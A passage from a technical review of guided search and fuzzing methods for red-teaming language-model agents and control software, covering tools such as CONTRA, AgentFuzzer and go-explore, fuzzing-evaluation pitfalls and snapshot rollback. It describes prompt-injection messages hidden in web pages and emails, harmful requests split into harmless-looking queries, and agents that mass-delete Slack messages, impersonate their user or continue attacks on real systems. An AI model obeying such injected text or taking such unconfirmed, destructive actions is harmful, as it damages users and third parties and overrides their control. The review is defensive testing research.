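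According to Lin and colleagues, BOA uses as many tokens for most models as 10 to 20 ordinary samples would. Those samples would be the obvious baseline, but they compared BOA only with the single greedy run. Greedy decoding also differs from the settings that BOA searched, which let the models choose less likely tokens. A few ordinary samples at those settings would have revealed some of the same failures. If one sample in ten is unsafe, 15 samples have a 79% chance of including an unsafe one, but the chance falls to 1.5% if one in a thousand is unsafe, and a search could then be far better. The published scores do not show how likely the unsafe trajectories were, so we cannot tell from them how much of BOA's advantage over the greedy run came from searching.

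The tasks were also short. If 12,800 tokens are enough for about 15 samples, each sample is roughly 850 tokens long, compared with 426,000 for one of the bug-fixing runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

### Searching an agent's steps without finishing the run

An agent that searches the web can break up a harmful request into queries that each look harmless. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of MCTS to find trajectories where this happens. Each branch is one step, in which the agent writes a search query, extracts information from the results, or gives its answer. The search picks branches using Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule.

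COMPASS skips most of the rollouts. Instead, a language model reads the steps so far and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well they hide the harmful purpose and how likely they are to end in a harmful answer. This estimate replaces the average score in the selection rule. The tester doesn't have to finish a run each time the tree grows, but the search then depends on how the evaluating model rates danger. In ordinary MCTS, repeated rollouts from a harmless branch would eventually lower its score. If the evaluating model keeps overrating a branch, more estimates from the same model may not correct the mistake.

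Shen and colleagues use the trajectories to train safer agents. When a run ends in a harmful answer, they find the first step whose risk passed a threshold and ask a model to write a safer version of it. They train the agent to prefer the safer version, and do the same for later steps in the run. They also use steps with high estimated risk from runs that ended harmlessly. A tester who only reports failures would discard those runs, although they may show where the agent nearly went wrong. The experiments mainly evaluate the trained agents, so they provide more evidence about the value of the training data than about how quickly the search finds failures.

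### A driver with unreliable sensors

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners* (2026), Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues at the University of Illinois searched the agent's surroundings instead. They had language models drive a car on a simulated highway. Each model read a description of nearby cars and chose one of five actions: merge left, merge right, accelerate, slow down, or carry on.

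The search can hide any of four kinds of sensor data (position, speed, acceleration and lane), add noise, shuffle the order of the details, remove worked examples from the prompt, and tell the model to drive cautiously or aggressively. If the model must always see at least one kind of data, there are 15 combinations of sensors and

$$2\times15\times2\times2\times2=240$$

possible settings. A branch in the tree makes one change, and a node is the setting that results from all the changes so far.

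Chakraborty and colleagues freeze the simulation at one moment during the search, change what the model reads, and ask it for a decision five times. Deeper levels of the tree add more changes to the description of that moment, whereas in the aircraft tests each level was a later moment in the flight. The search can therefore find a combination of bad data that confuses the driving model, but not a crash that builds up over ten decisions.

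One of their scores measures how much the five decisions vary. If *C<sub>a</sub>* of them choose action *a*, the score is

$$U=-\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_a\frac{C_a}{5}\ln\frac{C_a}{5}$$

where the sum runs over the actions that the model chose at least once. Five identical decisions score 0 and five different ones score 1. A split of three to two scores 0.42, and a split of two, one, one and one scores 0.83.

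The reward for each change is the rise in this score. If hiding the speeds raises it from 0 to 0.42 and adding noise then raises it to 0.83, the two rewards are 0.42 and 0.41. The rewards always add up to the final score, so a detour doesn't increase a path's total reward. The tester can also see after each change whether it made the driver less certain.

This reward has no term for likelihood, unlike the one in the aircraft version of AST. A failed speed sensor counts the same as a failed lane sensor, even if one breaks far more often. The search therefore looks for the most confusing settings, regardless of how likely they are.

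Chakraborty and colleagues ran it on 20 highway scenes with three small open models. A full search used 1,000 iterations and covered nearly all the settings. Two cheaper searches covered about 60 each. The table gives the share of visited settings in which the five decisions included at least three different actions:

| Search | Llama 3.2 3B | Dolphin 3.0 8B | Qwen 3.0 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 iterations, full depth | 61% | 53% | 24% |
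| 64 iterations, full depth | 64% | 54% | 18% |
| 100 iterations, up to five changes | 61% | 51% | 27% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the smaller searches are efficient because their results match those of the full search. Trying a quarter of the settings does seem to be enough to estimate how often a model's decisions are inconsistent. But if the smaller searches were good at finding confusing settings, these would make up a higher share of the settings they tried than in the full search, and the shares are about the same. Picking 60 settings at random would also give the same share on average. One likely reason is that confusing settings were so common, especially for Llama and Dolphin, that guiding the search could help very little. A tester could also try all 240 settings, which takes 1,200 decisions per scene.

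A score that measures wavering also misses consistent failures, since a driver that steers into another car five times out of five scores 0. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore tried a second score based on the simulator's own reward, which falls when the car crashes. They then used the settings this search had found to steer Qwen through new drives. Some of these prompts led to crashes, but the team found it hard to cause crashes consistently, perhaps because the new scenes differed from the 20 they had searched.

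The trees had mixed success in predicting when a model would waver in a new scene. The false alarm rate was 10.5% for Qwen with the full trees and 100% for Llama with the 64-iteration trees, though Llama wavered so often that its rate is based on few steady moments.

### Harmless settings and harmful actions

Many personal assistants read a set of files about themselves and their user before they start work. In OpenClaw, the assistant that VeriGrey tested with malicious add-ons, these files describe the assistant's personality, values and memories, the user's preferences, and tasks to repeat at regular intervals. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, July 2026) searches for versions of these files that look harmless but lead to serious damage. The search involves no attacker and uses ordinary, popular add-ons.

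Each node in CONTRA is a complete set of files, and each branch changes one file. Because an agent's instructions are part of the agent, every node is in effect a slightly different agent. A language model proposes changes that a real user might make. It is not allowed to ask for the harmful action or use tricks such as hidden instructions. CONTRA then runs the agent with simulated tools, and a judge decides whether the harmful action took place.

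CONTRA turns this verdict into a graded signal. The judge is a language model, so it assigns a probability *P* to the answer that the action took place. It also rates the safety of the whole run, *s*, from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. The score is

$$h=s\ln P$$

and values closer to 0 are better for the search. A run with *P* = 0.5 and *s* = 2 scores −1.4, and a run with *P* = 0.01 and *s* = 5 scores −23. This does a similar job to the miss distance between two aircraft, but it is less solid. A distance in feet measures the encounter itself, whereas *P* measures how sure the judge is about it.

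To choose which set of files to change next, CONTRA draws from everything it has tried. If there are *m* sets in the archive and *h*<sub>max</sub> is the best score so far, it picks set *i* with probability

$$p_i=\frac{0.2}{m}+0.8\,\frac{e^{0.4(h_i-h_{\max})}}{\sum_j e^{0.4(h_j-h_{\max})}}$$

If three sets score −1.4, −5 and −23, their probabilities of being chosen are 71%, 22% and 7%. The first term ensures that the worst set can still be chosen. The rule uses neither an average over later runs nor a visit count, so CONTRA is more like a fuzzer with a weighted queue than like MCTS.

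Nöther and colleagues tested 473 popular add-ons with 1,590 harmful actions, which a language model had tailored to each add-on. Each search tried up to 125 configurations and stopped at the first success. With Google's Gemma4-31b as the assistant, CONTRA triggered 39.2% of the actions and succeeded at least once on 75.1% of the add-ons. Successful configurations had 2.5 changed files on average. A separate judge rated 91.8% of these configurations benign.

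In one case, the assistant deleted large numbers of Slack messages. CONTRA had added a regular cleanup task and a principle called "Digital Hygiene", which presented deletion as one of the assistant's core skills and discouraged it from asking for confirmation. The files did not order a mass deletion. But the harmlessness judge checks only for direct requests and manipulation, so it could pass settings that a careful user would never choose.

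Regular tasks were especially risky, and 68.7% of the successful configurations included changes to the file that lists them. When the assistant worked through this list on its own, it seldom contacted the user before acting. Nöther and colleagues also saw the assistant interpret vague instructions in the most extreme way and make a mistake worse by trying to repair it. For instance, it sent a stream of emails after one had gone to the wrong person. A developer can act on these findings, for example by requiring confirmation before any scheduled deletion.

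Other models had similar problems. On a smaller test of 77 actions, the success rate ranged from 32.5% for GLM-4.7-flash to 75.3% for Ministral-3-14b.

The comparison with other methods is weaker evidence. On 100 add-ons, CONTRA caused 38.2% of the harmful actions, while directly asking for them worked 1.3% of the time and hiding the request in a tool's output worked 7.8%. Nöther and colleagues conclude that a badly configured agent is a greater risk than one under attack. However, CONTRA could improve its configurations over many runs, while no comparable search improved the wording of the hidden requests. VeriGrey's results show how much such a search can help an attacker.

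They also did not compare CONTRA with random changes to the files over the same number of runs. Some failures can perhaps be found without a guided search. For example, the assistant impersonated its user in a public Slack channel within two iterations, without any change to its configuration. The search took about eight GPU-hours per add-on, or nearly 3,800 for all 473, so it would be useful to know how many failures a simpler method would have found.

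### A family tree of hostile messages

In *AGENTFUZZER* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), a node is one version of a hostile message that an attacker hides in text the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The node's children are rewrites of that message. The fuzzer was later renamed AgentVigil, and Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate it in their baseline for VeriGrey.

AgentFuzzer picks a message and has a small language model shorten, expand or rephrase it, write a similar one, or combine it with another. It then tries the new message on a sample of many tasks. A single attempt shows only whether the attack worked, but the success rate across the sample can distinguish a slightly better message from a slightly worse one. AgentFuzzer adds a bonus if the message works on a task where no earlier message had worked.

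Wang and colleagues call their selection method MCTS-based. Like MCTS, it gives a bonus to messages with few visits, but it has no rollout because every message is already complete. After each test, the program updates the visit counts of the message's ancestors but not their scores, so a mediocre message keeps its mediocre score even if several of its rewrites are excellent.

In the customer-record tree, all the runs below a node begin with the same responses, so their average describes what tends to happen after that beginning. In this tree, related messages have similar wording, but the agent starts from scratch with each one and may act quite differently, so the method works only to the extent that rewriting a good message tends to produce another good one.

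On the AgentDojo benchmark, with OpenAI's o3-mini running the agent, handwritten messages from the benchmark succeeded on 38% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues' starting inputs succeeded on 63% before any search. Ten rounds of search, with three new messages in each, raised this to 71%. Of the 33-point gain, 25 points came from better starting inputs and 8 from the search. On a second benchmark, in which GPT-4o used websites, the figures were 36%, 54% and 70%, and the search contributed almost as much as the starting inputs. The search also had more runs on this benchmark, since each round produced ten new messages instead of three.

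Wang and colleagues then replaced their selection method with random choice, and the success rate rose markedly more slowly, which is evidence that guidance helped. But this change removed both the scoring and the tree-based selection, so the experiment cannot show whether the tree contributed anything. A plain list of messages ranked by the same scores might have worked just as well.

The improved messages also worked much better on some models than on others. The next table shows how often the five best messages succeeded on tasks that the search had not used:

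| Model | AgentDojo, handwritten | AgentDojo, AgentFuzzer | Websites, handwritten | Websites, AgentFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% | 29% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | 51% | 42% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Not tested | Not tested | 50% | 67% |

The experiments covered five models, all now old. The search used o3-mini on AgentDojo and GPT-4o on the websites, and the gains carried over to new tasks for those two models. They also carried over to GPT-4o-mini and, on the websites, to Gemini. On both benchmarks, Claude was more vulnerable to the handwritten messages than to those from the search, and so was GPT-4o on AgentDojo. A tester who reused the o3-mini messages on GPT-4o would have underestimated its weakness, a problem that running a new search for each model avoids.

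AgentFuzzer's success rate on o3-mini also fell when the harness used a defence that repeated the user's request after each tool result. It dropped from 71% to 12%, below the 21% of the handwritten messages. Wang and colleagues had produced AgentFuzzer's messages without this defence in place, so the 12% measures how well the defence stops existing messages. A search run against the defence might find more effective ones.

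### Trees of questions

*ProbeLLM* applies tree search to single questions. Each node contains a question whose answer the program can check, along with the model's reply. At the top of the tree, the search chooses between looking for new topics and making small changes to existing questions. Below that, it follows branches where the model has often answered incorrectly. Unlike AgentFuzzer, it adds each result to the record of every question along the path, so a question gains priority when its variants cause errors.

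Llama-3.1 8B got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, depending on the benchmark that supplied the starting questions. It got 35% to 67% wrong with two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR. A method can easily raise this error rate by asking many variants of one hard question, just as MCTS found thousands of near-identical failures in the flight software. ProbeLLM therefore groups the failures it finds by type of mistake. For the same model, it found 19 groups, while the existing benchmarks produced 4. About 37% of the failures it found did not fit into any group, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR.

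A ProbeLLM test case costs less than ten cents and uses about 3,000 to 6,000 tokens on average, so a tester can afford a fairly large tree. The same number of bug-fixing runs would use roughly 70 to 150 times as many tokens. ProbeLLM's search does not cover tool calls, and it cannot find a failure that depends on what an agent did several steps earlier.

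## Whether guided search beats random testing at equal cost

Researchers testing language-model agents have mostly compared their tools with other guided searches or with a single ordinary run, and less often with random testing on the same budget. U-Fuzz, a partial exception, found over three times as many memory failures as random mutation in the same number of executions. Better evidence comes from tests of software that controls simulated cars, aircraft and robots. In one study, a simple guided search found more failures than random testing in six cases out of seven. A more elaborate version, which also favoured novelty, found no more failures than the simple one and usually took over twice as long.

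### MDPFuzz and its measure of novelty

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) described *MDPFuzz*, a fuzzer for software that makes a sequence of decisions. The name comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. They used it to test two programs that drive a car in the CARLA simulator, a neural network that steers an aircraft away from others, a team of three agents in a simple game, and a walking robot.

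MDPFuzz changes only the starting situation, such as the positions of the cars, and then lets the simulation run. Pang and colleagues left later moments alone because changing them could create impossible sequences, for instance a car that suddenly jumps to another lane. A collision or a fall counts as a failure. If a run ends safely, MDPFuzz keeps its starting situation in either of two cases:

- The run earned a lower total reward than the run it came from. The reward is the environment's score for driving, flying or walking well, so a low total suggests trouble.
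- The run went through an unfamiliar sequence of states.

To measure familiarity, MDPFuzz estimates how densely its earlier runs cover the new sequence:

$$p(s_0,\ldots,s_M)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-1}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state at step *t*, and each fraction is the density of one state given the state before it. MDPFuzz estimates these densities by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the states it has already seen. It counts a sequence as new if its density is below 0.01, and then adds that sequence to the fit. In one illustration, a new sequence's density rises from 0.008 to 0.048 after the update, so a near-copy would no longer count as new.

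In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found between 81 and 162 failures in each of the five systems, averaged over three runs. Pang and colleagues did not compare it with random testing, but they began each test by drawing starting situations at random. For one of the driving programs, two hours of this random sampling produced one crash. At that rate, 12 hours would produce about six, compared with 162 for MDPFuzz. One crash is too few to estimate the rate well, but the gap suggests that some of the guidance helped.

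The MDPFuzz paper credits the novelty measure in particular, because the tool found fewer failures when it used only the reward. On the aircraft system, the reward-only version ran out of starting inputs after about four hours, while the full version found 37 more failures in the next eight hours.

### The simpler version did better

Mazouni and Gotlieb tried to reproduce these results and found serious bugs in the code. In the three-agent game, the fuzzer stored the final state of a run instead of its starting state, so many of its new tests began where an earlier run had finished. In the robot test, about 20% of the supposedly changed inputs were identical to the originals.

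The comparison between the two versions was also flawed. The published code included a reward-only version for only one system, the robot, and that version still calculated novelty without using it, which left less time to run tests. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original experiments slowed the reward-only version in the same way, though they acknowledge that this would not explain all the difference.

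After they repaired the code, the reward-only version found more failures in three of the four environments. In those three, it ran as many tests as the full version in less than half the time. The novelty measure helped only in the driving simulator.

They then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch, added random testing, and included three more tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and driving a taxi around a grid. Each method had 5,000 tests, which for the fuzzers included the tests that filled the initial queue. They ran everything with five random seeds, or three in the driving simulator.

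Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in every task except the spacecraft landing, where all three methods did about equally well. The reward-only fuzzer always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz, including 33% more in the driving simulator and 175% more on the aircraft system. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of settings for the novelty measure, and none made it worthwhile.

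Methods that run the same number of tests can take different amounts of time. MDPFuzz took more than twice as long as the reward-only fuzzer in every task except driving, where the simulation itself is slow. The reward-only fuzzer spent nearly all its time running tests, as random testing usually does, so its advantage over random testing should largely hold when both run for the same amount of time.

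These results count against one way of measuring novelty but support guided search in general. The reward-only fuzzer still uses results from earlier tests, because it keeps inputs that lower the reward and returns more often to inputs where a tiny change has a large effect on the reward. This method is harder to apply to language-model agents because most of their tasks have no such reward.

The spacecraft lander failed from only about 0.5% of starting situations, which made this by far the hardest task. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested four million evenly spaced starting situations and found that the failures lay in clusters. Neither fuzzer exploited this clustering, although a guided search should be able to, since one failure makes others nearby more likely. Mazouni and Gotlieb suggest that the way the fuzzers change their inputs may be the reason.

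Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. In the driving simulator and the three-agent game, the failures from random testing appeared widely spread, while those from the fuzzers appeared in a few clusters. This evidence is rough because it comes from reducing up to 406 dimensions to a two-dimensional plot.

### A different measure of novelty

Novelty may still help if a fuzzer measures it differently. He, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a fuzzer called CureFuzz in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*. They first presented it in April 2024, five months before the MDPFuzz replication appeared, so it is an alternative to MDPFuzz rather than an answer to the criticism.

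CureFuzz uses two small neural networks to measure how novel a run is. The first has fixed random weights, so it turns each state into an arbitrary but consistent set of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the states that the fuzzer visits. Its predictions improve for familiar kinds of states and stay poor for unfamiliar ones, so a larger error indicates a more novel state. CureFuzz averages this error over all the states in a run.

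He and colleagues gave each fuzzer 12 hours and repeated the tests five times. The table gives the average number of failures, including those for CureFuzz with its novelty measure switched off:

| System | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car trained by trial and error | 120 | 46 | 295 |
| Car trained on expert driving | 86 | 53 | 181 |
| Aircraft | 183 | 46 | 268 |
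| Three-agent game | 52 | 29 | 85 |
| Walking robot | 126 | 367 | 658 |

Switching off novelty in CureFuzz reduced the number of failures it found in all five systems, the opposite of what Mazouni and Gotlieb found for MDPFuzz. Computing time may partly explain the difference. CureFuzz's calculations took at most 0.011 seconds per test, while MDPFuzz's took up to 0.985 seconds.

CureFuzz without novelty may be an unusually weak baseline. On the aircraft system, it found only a quarter as many failures as MDPFuzz, whereas the reward-only fuzzer in the replication found nearly three times as many as MDPFuzz. The two fuzzers choose their inputs by different rules, and He and colleagues may have designed theirs to work well only with novelty. They also ran MDPFuzz using code in which Mazouni and Gotlieb later reported bugs, and they did not compare CureFuzz with random testing. Their results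 show that novelty helps CureFuzz, but not that CureFuzz beats the reward-only fuzzer or random testing.

CureFuzz's advantage also depends on what counts as a distinct failure. To count them, He and colleagues divided each dimension of the state space into equal intervals and recorded how many of the resulting cells contained a failure. In the same runs of the car trained by trial and error, CureFuzz found failures in 11% more cells than MDPFuzz with five intervals per dimension, 70% more with ten and 200% more with a hundred.

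### Go-explore with a language-model agent

In *Large Empirical Case Study* (January 2026), Bhatt, Wood and colleagues adapted go-explore, the method that succeeded in the hardest crosswalk scenario, to test an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The agent could use files, email, the web and a command line, and some of the files contained hostile instructions.

The search keeps an archive of the states it has reached. It favours states with few visits, tries up to 12 variations from each, and adds any new states to the archive. Two states count as the same if their "signatures" match. The simpler of the two main signatures contains only the names of the tools the agent has called. The other also includes the tools' inputs and outputs and the latest messages from the user. A refusal to delete a file and a refusal to run a command both involve no tool calls, so the simpler signature treats them as the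 same state.

Bhatt and colleagues distinguish findings from verified attacks. A finding is any run that a detection rule flagged. A verified attack requires the agent to read hostile text and then immediately carry out a dangerous action that succeeds. They estimate that 70% to 90% of the findings were false alarms.

They compared the two signatures using five random seeds, with 90 seconds for each search. These are the numbers of findings:

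| Random seed | Tool names only | Detailed signature |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The detailed signature does more than twice as well on average only because of seed 42. Without that seed, both signatures average exactly 1.75. Bhatt and colleagues rightly conclude that a comparison based on a single seed is unreliable.

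However, Bhatt and colleagues used only seed 42 for most of their other questions, including whether it helps to give the search extra points for signs of an attack. With the detailed signature, these bonuses appeared to reduce the findings from 16 to 1, which the researchers call a collapse. But 16 was an outlier among the five seeds. The other four averaged 1.75 findings without bonuses, so one finding with bonuses is unremarkable.

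In another test, the search with bonuses produced 18 findings and the basic search produced 2, but neither found a verified attack. The scoring may explain this. A verified attack was worth at least 100 points, but the search also gained 5 points each time a detection rule fired, so it could raise its score by collecting false alarms. Any guided search with an unreliable judge runs this risk, though one run per setting is too few to tell how often the problem occurs.

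Bhatt and colleagues also report that a 90-second search combining the bonuses, the detailed signature and prompts aimed at dangerous tools produced no findings, and the agent never called a tool. A 180-second search with the enhancements and the same seed produced five verified attacks. The enhancements therefore do not always cancel each other out, though they seemed to in the shorter run.

Bhatt and colleagues ran many searches in parallel, each with its own random seed and 60 seconds. With 20 searches, they found four types of attack. With 100, they found more attacks, 54 in all, but no new types. A tester looking for variety might therefore stop at about 20 and change something else. But they identified only five broad types in the whole study, so the number had little room to grow. When the agent had a filter against hostile text, every verified attack was of the same type, however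 many searches they ran.

The study cannot show whether go-explore does better than random testing, because Bhatt and colleagues did not run random fuzzing themselves. The figures they list for it, 5 to 10 findings and no verified attacks, are typical of other research. They also tested an old model, the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, and an agent that can work for hours may fail in quite different ways.

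### How to make the comparison fair

Research on ordinary fuzzers has similar problems. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers and found a problem in every evaluation. To see how much these problems matter, they then compared AFL with AFLFast, the version that chooses more carefully how many variants to make.

Single runs were misleading. On nm, a small program that lists the names in a compiled file, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. The length of the test also mattered. In another comparison on nm, the median number of crashes after 6 hours was 4 for AFLFast and 0 for AFL, but after 24 hours it was 8 for AFLFast and 14 for AFL. A fair comparison therefore reports results at several test lengths.

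Even three runs per method are too few. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers in *SoK* and pointed out that a widely used statistical test can never find a significant difference with three runs each. The test uses only the order of the results. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these, every result from one method beats every result from the other. If the methods were equally good, a win this complete would therefore happen by chance 10% of the time, above the usual 5% limit. With five runs each, the chance falls to 2 in 252, or 0.8%.

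Five runs are enough to detect a difference only when it is large and consistent. If the averages and spread in Bhatt and colleagues' table were typical, a tester would need roughly 45 random seeds per signature for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For agents with long runs, running that many seeds may cost more than the rest of the test.

All methods also need the same starting inputs, because these can decide which method wins. Klees and colleagues included a version of AFL with its feedback switched off, which is close to random testing with altered copies of the starting file. The table gives the median number of crashes after 24 hours for nm and for FFmpeg, a program that processes video:

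| Program and starting file | AFL without feedback | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, empty file | 0 | 382.5 | 369.5 |
| FFmpeg, valid video | 5,000 | 102 | 129 |
| nm, empty file | Not tested | 448 | 1,239 |
| nm, valid program | Not tested | 23 | 24 |

Random changes will almost never turn an empty file into a valid video, but if they start from a valid video, they can reach code deep in the program straight away. The 5,000 figure probably exaggerates this effect, because AFL uses feedback to discard repeated crashes and this version had no feedback. For an agent, a realistic task or a well-written hostile message can serve the same purpose as the valid video. In AgentFuzzer's tests, better starting messages often achieved more than the search that followed.

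Repeated failures can distort the results even more. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 inputs that crashed one program, all classed as unique by AFL, and ran them on later versions to see which repairs stopped the crashes. Nine repairs stopped nearly all of them. AFLFast had found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, but its lead in actual bugs was small and could have been due to chance.

Testers can apply the same rule to agents by treating two failures as one if a single repair prevents both. If requiring confirmation before every deletion would stop 300 of the failures that a search found, those 300 count as one. The agent's randomness makes the rule harder to apply than it is for ordinary programs, because a failure may disappear on the next run even without a repair.

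An equal budget has to cover everything each method uses. Schloegel and colleagues found one paper that gave each fuzzer the same number of executions, which favours slow fuzzers, and four that gave their own method extra time to prepare. For agents, the judge's token use is often overlooked. Suppose running the agent and judging the result takes 450,000 tokens, and a guided search uses another 150,000 per run to score intermediate steps and write the next input. With 45 million tokens, random testing gets 100 runs and the guided search gets 75. If both methods got 100 runs, the guided search would use 15 million more tokens.

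Finally, researchers should remove one component at a time. Schloegel and colleagues did this with DARWIN, an award-winning fuzzer that uses simulated evolution to decide how to change its inputs. When they replaced only the evolution with random choices, they found no significant difference in how much code the fuzzer covered. The VeriGrey study also removed components separately, whereas the AgentFuzzer study removed the scoring and the tree together.

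### When guidance should pay off

Guided search is cheaper on average if it reduces the number of runs by a larger factor than it raises the cost of each run. Let *N* be the average number of runs before the first failure and *C* the cost of one run, including the judge. Guidance pays if

$$\frac{N_{\text{random}}}{N_{\text{guided}}}>\frac{C_{\text{guided}}}{C_{\text{random}}}$$

In the customer-record example, guided search needs 17 runs if the first three right responses leave a trace, while random testing needs 625. Each guided run can then cost up to 36 times as much as a random one, and guided search will still be cheaper overall. If only the first response leaves a trace, that limit falls to 4.8 times. If no response leaves a trace, any extra cost per run is wasted.

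Guidance should therefore help most when a failure takes several unusual steps to reach and the tester can measure progress towards it, as in the aircraft tests. VeriGrey's feedback also helped most on the harder tasks.

Random testing should do about as well as guided search, or better, when failures are common, when the starting inputs are already close to failure, or when the feedback is a poor indicator of danger. For example, failures were common in the highway tests, and go-explore's bonuses could reward false alarms. Even when failures are rare, guided search may not do better, as the spacecraft lander shows.

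A tester who doesn't know which situation applies can start with random runs and use them as starting inputs for a fuzzer, as Mazouni and Gotlieb did with the first part of each fuzzer's 5,000 tests. If those runs contain many failures, guidance may be unnecessary. If they contain none, the tester can check whether the feedback signal at least distinguishes some safe runs from others before using the remaining tests for guided search.

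## Whether a search can return to an earlier state

A random test starts every run from the beginning, so the tester never has to restore an earlier state. Tree search and Go-Explore pick a point in the middle of an old run and try different actions from there. This is easy in a board game, where a program can store a position in a few bytes. An agent that is 40 steps into a task has changed files, started programs and perhaps sent emails, and a search can branch from that point only if the tester can recreate the state.

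### How much a way back saves

Suppose a run lasts 50 steps and a tester wants 100 branches from step 40. Starting each branch from the beginning takes 100 × 50 = 5,000 steps. If the tester can save the state at step 40, the first 40 steps happen only once and each branch adds ten, which makes 1,040. For *B* branches from step *d* of a run with *T* steps, the two totals are

$$\text{full replay}=BT,\qquad\text{saved state}=d+B(T-d)$$

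The saving is large only when the branches start late. From step 10, the saved state would still leave 4,010 steps to run.

Being able to return to an earlier state reduces the number of tool calls even when nothing guides the search. In the customer-record example, trying all 625 combinations from the beginning takes 2,500 tool calls, four for each. A tester who could save the state after every response would need 5 calls for the first response, 25 for the second, 125 for the third and 625 for the fourth, or 780 in all.

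### Four ways to go back

The simplest way to return to an earlier state is to replay the run from the start with the same random seeds. This works for repeatable simulators, including the ones in the aircraft tests. It is unreliable for language models, as the two Django runs showed.

A tester can instead replay the recorded messages. The harness copies the conversation up to step 40 into a new run, and the model continues from there. This reproduces the messages exactly, without the model having to generate the first 40 steps again. But the conversation may describe files that do not exist on the new machine, so the tester must either rerun the recorded commands or simulate the tools from step 40 on.

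A snapshot saves the machine's state, ideally both its files and the memory of its running programs. Some coding agents reset only the files, so a program that is still running may hold the contents of a file that no longer exists.

Finally, the server that runs the model can cache the intermediate results the model calculates for each token and reuse them in other branches that begin with the same text. This doesn't restore anything in the environment, but it reduces computation. Without a cache, the model processes the whole conversation again at every step, so late steps take more computation than early ones. If every step adds the same amount of text, saving the state at step 40 cuts the number of steps by 79% but the amount of text processed by only 64%. A cache recovers most of the difference.

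### Saving only what changed

Snapshots used to be slow because they copied everything. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, 12.2% of the program memory and about 0.005% of the files changed between the steps of a coding agent's tree search.

DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. To save the files, it freezes the current layer of edits and puts an empty layer on top for new ones. To save the memory, it makes a frozen copy of the running program, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. It returns to an earlier state by switching to the old layers and starting a new program from the frozen copy.

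Dong and colleagues compared this with other methods on recorded searches for bug fixes:

| Method | Time to save | Time to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the recorded commands | One copy at the start | 14.2 seconds |
| Firecracker, incremental snapshots | 0.65 seconds | 2.57 seconds |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| E2B | 1.07 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

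Rerunning the old commands took about half of the 14.2 seconds, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took most of the rest. A search with 30 iterations went back to an earlier state about 28 times, so returning this way would add more than six minutes. E2B would add about 12 seconds for going back and another 28 for saving. DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's reply, so saving causes no delay.

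Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time with E2B, 46.3% with CubeSandbox and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. These shares were measured with a fairly small model and would be lower for an agent that waits longer for each reply. Cutting the delay from 14 seconds to half a second probably matters more to most testers than cutting it from half a second to two milliseconds.

Snapshots can take up too much storage in a long search, and a tester can't simply delete the oldest ones because MCTS may return to any branch. When DeltaBox kept every snapshot, its memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 saves. It can reduce this growth by not saving after steps that only read files, which made up 77% of all steps, and rerunning those steps when necessary.

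Fast snapshots also help with judging. Checking an agent's work often means running a test suite, which leaves temporary files behind. DeltaBox saves the state before the check and restores it afterwards, so the check doesn't alter the run.

### What a snapshot cannot undo

A snapshot covers only the machine it was taken on. In the PocketOS case, restoring the agent's machine would have returned the agent to the moment before it deleted the storage volume, but it would not have brought back the volume, which was at the hosting company. Restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email either, so a search that runs 100 branches from a point just before the agent sends an email could send 100 copies.

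Dong and colleagues repeat harmless requests, such as package downloads, after returning to an earlier state. Undoing changes to an outside database requires the service's cooperation, for example through a transaction that it can cancel. Otherwise, the harness can hold outgoing messages until the search is over. Testers more often avoid the problem by running copies of the services inside the snapshot or by simulating them, though a simulation may not behave like the real service.

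Traces of an abandoned branch can also survive in the agent's stored sessions and long-term memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a complete rollback has to remove the branch from both. The model's cache can also hold leftovers, which the paper examines in seven families of open models. Rebuilding the cache fixed every failure. According to the paper, the problem should mainly affect servers that keep one session open throughout, and be less common on those that reuse a cache only when the text matches exactly.

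A hosted model is itself an outside service, so when the harness resends a request after a rollback, it may get a different answer. This helps testers explore what else the agent might have done. Anthropic used such resampling to investigate cybersecurity exercises in which its models had broken into real systems by mistake. In one run, an internal research model stopped its attack once it had identified the target as real. When Anthropic resampled that run, the model continued the attack in most of the new branches.

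### When the same node does not repeat

MCTS treats all runs that pass through a node as having reached the same situation. If the tester returns to a node by replaying the earlier steps and the agent departs from them, some of those runs never reach that situation.

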